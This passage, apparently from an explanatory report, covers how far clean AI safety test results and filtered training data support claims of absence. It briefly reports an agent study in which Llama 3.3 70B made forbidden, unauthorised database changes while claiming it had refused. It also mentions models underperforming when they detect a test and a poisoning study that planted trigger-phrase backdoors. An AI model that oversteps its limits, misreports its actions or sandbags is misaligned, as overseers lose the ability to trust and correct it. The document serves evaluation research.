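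How confident a buyer should be after a clean result depends on how likely the system was to be bad before the test. Suppose a test passes only 5 per cent of bad systems. Of 100 systems on the market, 95 are bad, with failure rates right at the cut-off, and the other 5 never fail. About five of the bad systems will pass, along with the five good ones, so about half of the systems with a clean result are bad.

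Kaur measures the strength of the evidence separately from that starting belief, with a likelihood ratio. It compares the chance of a clean test if the system has some high rate of harm with the chance if it has a lower one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − high rate) ÷ (1 − low rate)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the test did not help distinguish the two rates, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the lower one. For 520 clean prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44 per cent chance. A test of a given size is less informative about rarer harms. If the rates were instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result would lower the chance of the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 7.

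How small the ratio needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. That regulator should require a ratio of 0.01 or less, which takes 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, and sets the undemanding standard that a clean result should halve the odds of the higher rate against a rate half as large. The lowest rate for which a benchmark can manage this is

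ln 2 ÷ (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 in 100,000

Below that rate, no benchmark within the limit can provide even this much evidence of safety. Kaur thinks developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. The preprint does not claim that any particular harm is this rare, since nobody has good measurements of the rates for chemical or biological weapons.

The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and a developer who could run a million would lower the boundary tenfold. Finding enough suitable prompts and scoring the replies accurately would probably be harder than generating a million replies. The trials have to be independent, so the developer would need a very large number of prompts that differ in more than wording. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then 300,000 trials will produce about 30 false alarms for people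 to check.

Kaur's audit of eight existing test suites also provides less evidence about AI models than it might seem to, because the calculation uses only one fact about each suite, its number of prompts. The harm rates are assumptions, taken from published estimates and applied to all eight suites even though they measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, for example, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. If an old model's harm rate is 1 in 100, the chance of detecting that a new model has half that rate ranges from 14.9 per cent for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3 per cent for SafetyBench, with 2,100. A tester would need roughly 3,700 prompts for each model to reach 80 per cent. But certifying that a single model is below 1 in 100 takes only 299 prompts with no harmful responses, and seven of the eight suites have that many prompts. The audit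 therefore supports the claim that suites like these can be large enough to test for common harms but are far too small for rare ones.

### When one failure is weaker evidence than none

Kaur finds that a clean test can be stronger evidence of a low failure rate than a test with one failure. Suppose again that a system is tested on 520 prompts, and that its failure rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. It would fail about five times on average at the higher rate, and between two and three times at the lower. A single failure is below both averages, so it favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1. A clean test favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1.

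If a system's failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, most tests of 520 prompts will find no failures whichever rate is true. A clean test favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, while a single failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1. If the rates are instead 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a single failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean test, measured in bits (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio). With 520 prompts, the two results are equally informative when the higher rate is about 1.3 in 1,000 and the lower rate is half that. With more prompts, they are equally informative at lower rates.

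This comparison makes sense only for claims about rates. If a company claims that its model cannot produce instructions for a nerve agent at all, one reproducible set of instructions refutes the claim, and no number of trials that find nothing can prove it. Kaur makes the same distinction.

### Planning the test in advance

A tester who wants to certify absence should first assume that the rate is at or above the cut-off, and reject that assumption only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets this up as a one-sided statistical test. With no successes in n trials, the test amounts to the rule of three. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied the method to published results and found that several widely cited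 evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims made with them. Their abstract doesn't name the evaluations.

A test that allows no harmful replies will sometimes fail a good system. With a cut-off of 1 harmful reply in 100, a tester can run 299 prompts and fail any system that gives a harmful reply. A system at the cut-off then has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but a system with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 26 per cent chance of failing. If the tester runs 473 prompts and allows one harmful reply, the system at the cut-off still has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the better system's chance of failing drops to 8 per cent.

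The tester must choose the number of trials before seeing the results, or use a method designed for stopping early. Suppose a company runs 299 prompts, gets a failure, dismisses it as a fluke, then runs 299 more without a failure and reports only the second batch. Allowing a second attempt almost doubles the chance of passing a system whose failure rate is at the cut-off, to nearly 10 per cent. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), a paper on comparing robot controllers, describes the same problem when researchers add trials to a test designed for a fixed number, and proposes a test that lets them decide when to stop as results come in.

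Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's version uses the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running likelihood ratio between two failure rates, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Every clean trial moves the ratio slightly towards the lower rate, and every failure cancels about 250 clean trials. The tester stops when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in favour of either rate. A system that never fails passes after 326 trials, and one with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 needs about 400 on average. A test with a fixed number of trials and similar error rates needs 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40 per cent when the capability is absent.

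Testing for many capabilities at once makes a false certification more likely. If a company tests a model for ten dangerous capabilities, and all ten are right at their cut-offs, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one test will come out clean by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi cover two corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests has a 0.5 per cent risk of false certification instead of 5 per cent. At a cut-off of 1 in 100, each test then needs 528 clean prompts instead of 299. The Simes correction ranks the ten results by strength and sets a less strict standard for the weaker ones, but by itself it only shows that at least one of the capabilities is below its cut-off.

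A company that tests ten capabilities and advertises the absence of whichever ones come out clean needs to correct for running multiple tests. It needs no correction if it makes only the single claim that all ten are absent, and makes it only when every test is clean. The usual 5 per cent standard for each test is then enough, because if the claim is false, at least one capability is at or above its cut-off, and that capability's test had at most a 5 per cent chance of coming out clean.

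### Related prompts

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but benchmark writers often start from a few dozen templates and vary the wording. If a model refuses one request for help with a nerve agent, it will probably refuse the same request with "please" in front, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

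design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in each family, and ρ is the correlation between replies within a family, from 0 for unrelated replies to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose Alembic's 500 requests came from 20 templates with 25 variations each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 147. The upper confidence bound rises from 0.6 per cent to about 2 per cent, and Alembic no longer meets its cut-off of 1 per 100. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be 20 and the bound would be about 14 per cent.

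As Kaur notes, putting the effective sample size into the rule of three is only an approximation. A tester who reports a bound should model the correlation directly, for instance with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure rate vary between families. But the correlation, ρ, is hard to estimate from a test with no failures, because the results can't show whether failures cluster. The tester would have to use a value from another model or an earlier version that did fail.

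Sampling several replies to each prompt raises a similar difficulty. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts. Anthropic reported that four prompts had led to a reply worse than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for prompts, but this does not measure how often users receive a bad reply. About half the replies to one of the four prompts were bad, but the report does not give the total for all 1,640 replies, so readers cannot calculate the rate.

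### Test prompts and real use

A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of prompt the testers used. A model that fails on every request in Welsh can get a perfect score on a test in English, however long the test is. To extend the result to real use, someone has to show that the test prompts resemble what users send, or that the model responds to both in the same way.

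Kaur compared two popular benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a standard measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real messages. A second measure, which used a neural network to compare meaning, gave nearly the same result. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary traffic, though they weren't designed to. Kaur acknowledges that the prompts may be much closer to what attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

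In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when testing some tasks in a family justifies a conclusion about the whole family. They find that when a model has to work in several environments, the number of trials needed depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ.

### Positive controls

A test can also find nothing because it doesn't work. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises people who review drug trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before giving any weight to a report that there were none. Chemists check that a test works by running it on a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance. A DNA laboratory, for instance, adds a known amount of DNA to a blank sample and puts it through the whole procedure.

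The equivalent for an AI system is a reference model known to have the capability. Alembic's developer could train a version on unfiltered text, without the refusals, and send it the same 500 requests. Suppose people read the replies and find that the automatic grader recognises only half of those that contain real instructions. If the grader misses half of Alembic's harmful replies too, the rule of three becomes

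upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (0.5 × 500) = 1.2 per cent

and Alembic fails its cut-off. If the grader recognised none of them, the clean result would mean nothing.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a mathematical model of testing in which each test's sensitivity depends on how dangerous the system is. Testers often take the highest level of danger they detect as a lower bound on the true level. If their tests are weak, they will underestimate the danger and notice late that a system has crossed a threshold.

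A positive control also shows how much evidence a failed attack provides. Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a team of skilled red-teamers succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1/9. A fixed benchmark that has to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that. But if the team also succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, five failed campaigns in a row would be weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. A tester therefore needs to know how often an attack succeeds against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

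When a red-teamer sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial because the messages are not independent. According to Kaur, developers routinely build reference models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on those models. Even a published figure would overstate the test's success rate on a new model if the new model, unlike the reference model, underperforms when it detects a test.

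### One run per task

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, often behave differently when they repeat the same task. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems, and ran each task at least eight times. A program compared the company's database before and after each run to check whether the agent had made an unauthorised change that nobody could properly undo. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a board to approve a change.

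In the development stage, the agent did damage at least once in 13 combinations of model and task. On average, a single run of one of these combinations showed no damage 80 per cent of the time. Khurdi had designed the tasks with these same models, which weakens the result. Khurdi then tested three further models under rules fixed in advance, and a single run showed no damage 57.5 per cent of the time. This doesn't count as confirmation because it came from only five combinations, and Khurdi had set a minimum of eight.

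The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage in only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A tester who ran that task once would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no damage. The tester would need about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

No combination did damage on every run, hence the study's title, but Khurdi is cautious about generalising from this. None of the five confirmatory combinations did damage every time, and the exact formula for zero in five gives an upper confidence bound of 45 per cent, so up to that share of damaging combinations elsewhere might do damage every time. (The rule of three would give 60 per cent, because it is inaccurate for so few trials.) Khurdi also built the tasks to provoke damage at intermediate rates, so the study can't show how often agents do damage in ordinary work.

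One run per task is sometimes the right choice. A tester who has 320 runs and wants the average failure rate over many kinds of work should use 320 different tasks, because repeated runs of the same task are related and give less information about other tasks. A tester who wants to certify that an agent can safely make one particular kind of change should use the runs on that task. One run on each of 20 tasks isn't enough to call every one of them safe.

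The runs also need a reliable check of what happened. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but said it had refused. A grader who read only the agent's final message would have recorded those 12 runs as clean. The comparison of databases caught this behaviour, which a reading of the transcripts could have missed. It was largely confined to that model.

### Rare failures at high volume

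A product that gives ten million responses a day would fail 100 times a day at a failure rate of one in 100,000. That is the highest rate compatible with about 300,000 trials without a failure, assuming that the trials are independent and resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. Under the same assumptions, a test of 2,100 prompts that finds no failures is compatible with up to about 14,000 failures a day, and a test of 520 with up to about 57,000. To lower the bound to one failure a day, a tester would need 30 million responses without a failure, or three days of the product's entire traffic.

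## How is a cut-off for a "clean" training set chosen?

A developer who calls a training set clean has usually run a filter, a program that scores each document for how likely it is to contain unwanted material, and removed every document that scored above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more unwanted text but also removes more good text. Some developers try to balance the two, some fix the amount of text they are willing to lose, and some base the cut-off on the unwanted text they have already caught. None of the developers described below began by estimating how much unwanted text a model can be trained on without harm, although FDA's safety assessment took roughly that approach to gluten.

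### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest filter is a word list, which removes any document containing a listed term or combination of terms. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one used to remove text about AI, to test whether such text affects how models behave. The researchers wanted to miss as little of it as possible, so they accepted a list that flagged 9.30 per cent of the main training data. They doubt that the method would suit a commercial model. A word list can't distinguish a computer virus from a biological one, and it misses text that avoids the listed words.

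A classifier, which is a network trained on labelled examples to score each document, can take context into account. At a given cut-off, its filter recall is the share of the unwanted material that it removes, and its precision is the share of the removed material that was unwanted.

Suppose a training set has one trillion tokens, of which 1 per cent, or 10 billion, are unwanted. An invented classifier might perform like this at three cut-offs:

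| Cut-off | Filter recall | Precision | Unwanted tokens left | Good tokens removed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 90% | 2 billion | 0.9 billion | 0.85 |
| Medium | 90% | 75% | 1 billion | 3 billion | 0.82 |
| Low | 99% | 30% | 100 million | 23 billion | 0.46 |

Even if the filter catches 99 per cent of the unwanted text, 100 million tokens of it remain, about 0.01 per cent of the filtered set. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is 100,000 documents.

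The last column is a common way to choose between cut-offs:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A developer who maximises F1 here will pick the high cut-off, which leaves 20 times as much unwanted text as the low one. F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, which makes little sense if the unwanted text is about nerve agents. The low cut-off removes only 2.3 per cent of the good text, which most developers could spare.

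Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used the cut-off with the highest F1 by default because it balanced precision and recall most fairly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the highest-scoring documents until they had cut 20 per cent of all tokens. A developer who fixes the share in this way does not know how much unwanted text will remain. Glarou and Jaggi set the share for a comparison filter at 15 per cent for most models and 20 per cent for the largest, to keep general performance comparable.

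### Checking what the filter missed

A filter's precision is much easier to measure than its recall. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats documents with a safety score of 3 or more as harmful, which covers 4.7 per cent of the deduplicated documents. The researchers added commentary to these documents instead of deleting them, so a false alarm did little harm. They audited 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe and found that only 2.7 per cent were severe, while 61 per cent were harmless, including safety data sheets and source code. But the audit sampled only documents above the cut-off, so it could not show how many harmful ones scored below it.

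To find unwanted documents that the filter missed, someone has to read the documents it kept, where such text is rare. By the rule of three, confirming that Alembic met its cut-off of 20 nerve-agent documents per million would require reading 150,000 kept documents without finding one. The true residual was about 10 per million, so a sample that large has only a 22 per cent chance of containing none, even though the training set meets the cut-off. The checkers could read fewer documents by focusing on those that scored just below the filter's removal threshold, but they would then tend to miss any that the classifier had badly misjudged.

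A second classifier is cheaper than human readers, but it may disagree with the first. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a training pool with "0%" unsafe images is free of them only according to the labeller used to build it. In one such pool of 7.85 million images, a majority vote still classed 1.0 per cent, or about 78,500 images, as unsafe.

### Tokens or documents

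Rathi and Radford tested whether a developer could remove one field of knowledge from a model and keep a neighbouring one. They chose to remove medicine and keep biology because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their definition of medicine mostly followed the topics in three sets of exam questions. It included virology and human physiology but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or childcare, so a model "free of medicine" in this sense may have trained on many pages about depression. Commercial filters have boundaries too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

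O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford later also filtered single tokens, which they first had to label. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They kept 600 medical features and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling a whole training set this way would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a smaller classifier.

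According to that classifier, only about 23 per cent of the documents in the corpus, a collection of educational web pages, had no medical tokens. In another 37 per cent, more than 10 per cent of the tokens were medical. A separate document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in them were medical, so deleting those documents would remove as much non-medical text as medical text.

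Deleting those documents would also leave a lot of medical text in the training set. If 37 per cent of documents are more than 10 per cent medical and the filter removes 18 per cent, then at least 19 per cent of the original documents are more than 10 per cent medical and stay in. If all documents are the same length, medical tokens make up at least 2.3 per cent of what is left. A developer who counts documents could truthfully claim that no flagged document remains, even though the set has at least 23,000 medical tokens per million.

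The 23 per cent figure may make the corpus look more medical than it is. If a classifier wrongly flags one token in 1,000, a 1,000-token document with no medical content has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one flagged token. The figure for documents that are more than 10 per cent medical is less sensitive to isolated errors, so it is the better one to use.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights on data filtered at a range of cut-offs, which removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. They measured each model's loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text, on medical papers and on biology papers. For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering consistently raised biology loss less than document filtering did.

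They also trained models of different sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, at the default cut-off. For each one, they estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as it did. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model had used about 30 times that much computing, and the token-filtered model more than 7,000 times. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The 7,000-fold figure is for a version that replaced each medical token with a placeholder. In another version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them.

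When developers increase model size and training data together, the computing required grows roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million weights, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one with about 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million weights, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to be extrapolated from the trend line. The gap between the two methods is large regardless of the exact figure.

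This gap was much smaller on two medical exams, where both kinds of filtered model scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. On health questions that required written answers, token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering was also harder to undo. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after a leading unlearning method. After document filtering, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many as after unlearning.

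Filtering depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the cut-off made up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it also hurt performance on everything else. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when a model trained on unfiltered text for the first 40 per cent of training. Anyone who claims to have filtered "the training data" should therefore say which stages of training the filter covered.

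Medicine is a large subject that appears all over the web, so the figures for nerve agents would be different. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential tokens could get past a medical classifier because it detects text about medicine, which is not quite the same as text that teaches a model medicine. They also suggest that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

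### Share or count

If a few examples are enough to affect a model, a cut-off set as a percentage of the data could be the wrong kind of limit, because the same percentage allows more unwanted text in a larger training set. At 0.01 per cent, a training set of one trillion tokens could contain 100 million unwanted tokens, and a set of ten trillion could contain one billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in training data that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to teach the behaviour, but 100 were not. The extra clean text did not dilute the effect, even though the largest models trained on more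 than 20 times as much of it as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 35 per million tokens of the smallest model's training data and 1.6 per million of the largest's. Under a cut-off of 20 per million, the smaller training set would fail and the larger would pass, although both models learned the same behaviour.

However, Souly and colleagues studied a deliberate attack. The planted documents all taught one simple response to a phrase that presumably appeared nowhere else, so nothing in the clean data contradicted it. Stray pages about chemistry are more varied, and a model would have to combine them into a skill. In a related experiment, further training on clean text also gradually weakened a planted behaviour. The study shows that a tiny share of the training data can be enough to teach a narrow behaviour, but not how many pages it takes to teach a model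 chemistry.

Older evidence on languages is closer to the ordinary case. Researchers had noticed that models trained on "English" text handled other languages surprisingly well. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over every line of several English training sets, or over a sample of the largest. They counted a line as foreign if it scored above 0.6. Less than 1 per cent of the text was foreign, but that came to between 300,000 and 406 million tokens per training set. One set, C4, had already been filtered by a classifier meant to remove everything but English.

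They then tested the models on more than 50 languages. RoBERTa generally performed better in languages that had more text in its training data, with correlations of up to about 0.7. The correlation was weaker for BERT and T5, partly because they could not process some scripts properly. T5 still beat a deliberately multilingual model at labelling parts of speech in German and Portuguese.

One comparison suggests that the share of foreign text also matters. T5's training data had more foreign text in total than RoBERTa's but a smaller share (0.22 per cent against 0.78 per cent), and RoBERTa was much better at labelling parts of speech across languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer give the difference in share and RoBERTa's better handling of unfamiliar scripts as likely reasons. They did not retrain a model on purely English text, so they could not separate these two explanations or prove that the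 stray foreign text caused the cross-language ability.

No study here supports a single number, by share or by count, below which a model learns nothing. A developer who publishes only the share leaves out the count, which is what mattered in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Publishing the number of leftover documents and tokens as well would take no extra work.

### Lists of known items

For some material, a developer can compare each item with a list of known examples instead of scoring it. The comparison uses hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Identical files have the same hash, so a developer can remove known illegal images without anyone looking at them. But with the kinds of hash used in the following case, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code.

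LAION is a non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI. Its LAION-5B dataset has 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 live links led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse images. LAION (2023) replied that it had developed and published its own "rigorous filters", but it took the dataset down.

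To produce the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, LAION removed 2,236 links that matched hashes supplied by others, or one in every 2.6 million links in the dataset (LAION, 2024). The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection together supplied about 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. So few links would barely count towards a cut-off based on share, and nobody would accept a tolerance for this material.

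None of the lists was complete. The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, about half of the total. Thiel's matched 1,714, and the Internet Watch Foundation's matched only 18. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two separate catches, and the same method gives a rough idea of what all three lists missed. The Canadian list and Thiel's have slightly more than 600 links in common, so the estimate is

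1,129 × 1,714 ÷ 600 ≈ 3,200

or nearly 1,000 more than LAION removed. The method assumes that the lists are independent, which they aren't, because Thiel had also used information from the Canadian centre. The estimate is therefore only a reason to expect that another list would have found more.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead by then. That is fair for known images, but LAION also says the figure refutes claims of many thousands of such links in the dataset. Matching against a list can't show that, because it misses images that nobody has reported and known images that someone has cropped or saved in another format.

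LAION's most careful wording is that the new dataset is free of links known to its partners as of July 2024, which gives both the list and the date. This qualification is easily lost, as in the 404 Media headline *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse*. 404 Media also quotes an earlier reply to a researcher who had asked how LAION handled illegal material. The reply said there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

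LAION added a classifier to catch images that were not on the lists. In one version of the dataset, it removed 65 million links, or 1.1 per cent, that scored above 0.95 for unsafe content and that a keyword filter also flagged. LAION says it chose 0.95 because no known match scored lower and most scored above 0.99. However, according to its log, Thiel supplied hashes for 92 samples that scored below 0.95. In a stricter version, LAION removed 176 million links that scored above 0.45, a cut-off it chose by looking at images from earlier copies of the dataset. It claims only that this removed the majority of sexual and similar content.

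A small change in a cut-off can have a large effect if many items score close to it. When LAION first built the dataset, it used another automatic score to keep only images that matched their captions well enough. Knowing Machines' *Models all the way* found that 16 per cent of the images scored within 0.01 of that cut-off. Raising the cut-off by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million images.

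### Test questions in the training data

Developers also try to keep benchmark questions out of training data, because a model that has trained on the answers will score higher than it should. They call this decontamination, and usually do it by searching for overlapping text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a typical procedure. The developers searched all their training data for any 8-gram, a run of eight words or word pieces, that also appeared in one of 208 benchmarks. No more than 0.026 per cent of documents in any part of the data contained a match. The developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks whose results they report, so their decontamination claim does not cover the other 190.

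The length of the matching run is also a cut-off. A short run flags common phrases, while a long one misses lightly edited copies. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. None of these settings will catch an entirely reworded question.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such rewordings in 1 per cent of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They used one network to find the texts closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model to judge whether learning from a text would be enough to solve the question. They found at least one such text for every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and for 76 per cent of the questions in CodeForces, which uses competition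 problems.

One MBPP question, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data had a program that did the same job, with different code and a different description. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published decontamination methods on the pairs they had found, and none removed more than 6.5 per cent. Together, the methods removed 10.9 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo team's own checks had missed even exact copies. At least 49.5 per cent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, appeared word for word in the fine-tuning data. The team has since fixed this error.

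Training on reworded test questions can raise scores considerably. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other. When they mixed in rewordings at the rate they had estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000, accuracy on questions the model had not trained on still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, which they take as a sign that the model had learned the test and not the general skill. This inference is weak for MuSR because Olmo 3 scored barely above guessing on the related benchmark, which may have been too hard to show an improvement.

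Their definition of a duplicate is also very broad. Flattening a list is a standard programming exercise, and a training set with no examples of it would be poor for teaching a model to program. Someone who wants a training set free of benchmark questions has to decide how to distinguish a copied question from ordinary subject matter, and a better search method won't settle that.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that engineers found serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions, in 82 (59.4 per cent) of the 138 problems they reviewed. They reviewed only problems that one of OpenAI's models could not solve consistently, so the rate for all 500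 is probably lower.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the correct answer, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original bug fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's identification number. This is good evidence that the models had trained on at least some of the problems or their fixes, but OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 were affected. A model that failed to recite a fix might still have trained on it, which makes it much harder for outsiders to prove that something was left out of the training data.

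Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark as flawed too. OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, for which no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, and its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

For future benchmarks, OpenAI advises authors to password-protect the files. It also asks developers to filter strictly for canary strings, unique codes that authors put in a benchmark's files so that developers can find copies. A canary string works only if the copy still contains it. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified come from the public code of projects such as Django, a tool for building websites, and that code was online without a canary string before the benchmark existed.

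## Does a model trained without the data lack the capability?

A model trained without a subject's literature usually knows much less about that subject, at least when it works from memory. But it may learn some answers from related subjects, and a user can supply the missing material later. To measure the effect, researchers train models that differ only in their data and give them the same tests. *Deep Ignorance*, which covers biological threats, is the most detailed public study of this kind.

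### The filters in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, included more instructional and specialist material. The researchers made a word list by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats.

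Their strong filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, which came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing a classifier reviewed the documents that the word list had flagged, and the filter removed only those that the classifier also flagged, or 4.96 per cent of all annealing documents. The researchers had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, and by the classifier's judgement, nearly half of the annealing documents that the strong filter removed were acceptable.

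Despite this over-filtering, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. Running the filters took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

### A test with a high background reading

Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46 per cent, presumably because the question writers qualified the correct option more carefully. This high baseline makes differences in knowledge hard to detect. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they could reach 50 per cent, four points above that baseline, so a model that knew no biology but favoured long answers could have scored almost as well.

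They therefore used two stricter versions. One kept 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. The other was a cloze test with 1,076 questions, in which the testers never showed the model the options side by side. Instead, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, corrected for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

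The filtered models scored around chance on the cloze test. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models with circuit-breaking, a defence that scrambles a network's processing of harmful text. So the claim that filtering left the models with no measurable knowledge depends on the cloze test.

Currie's formulas give a rough idea of how much knowledge that test could miss. If the questions are independent, the score of a model that guesses on all 1,076 has a standard deviation of

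√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,076) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The detection limit is 3.29 times that, or about 4.3 points above chance. A model that knows some answers and guesses the rest gains 0.75 points for each 1 per cent of the answers it knows, so the test can reliably detect this knowledge only if the model knows nearly 6 per cent of the answers, or about 62. "At chance" here means that the model knows fewer than that.

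### Trying to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 documents. They went through the documents twice, using 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Other researchers had consistently undone earlier defences within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training.

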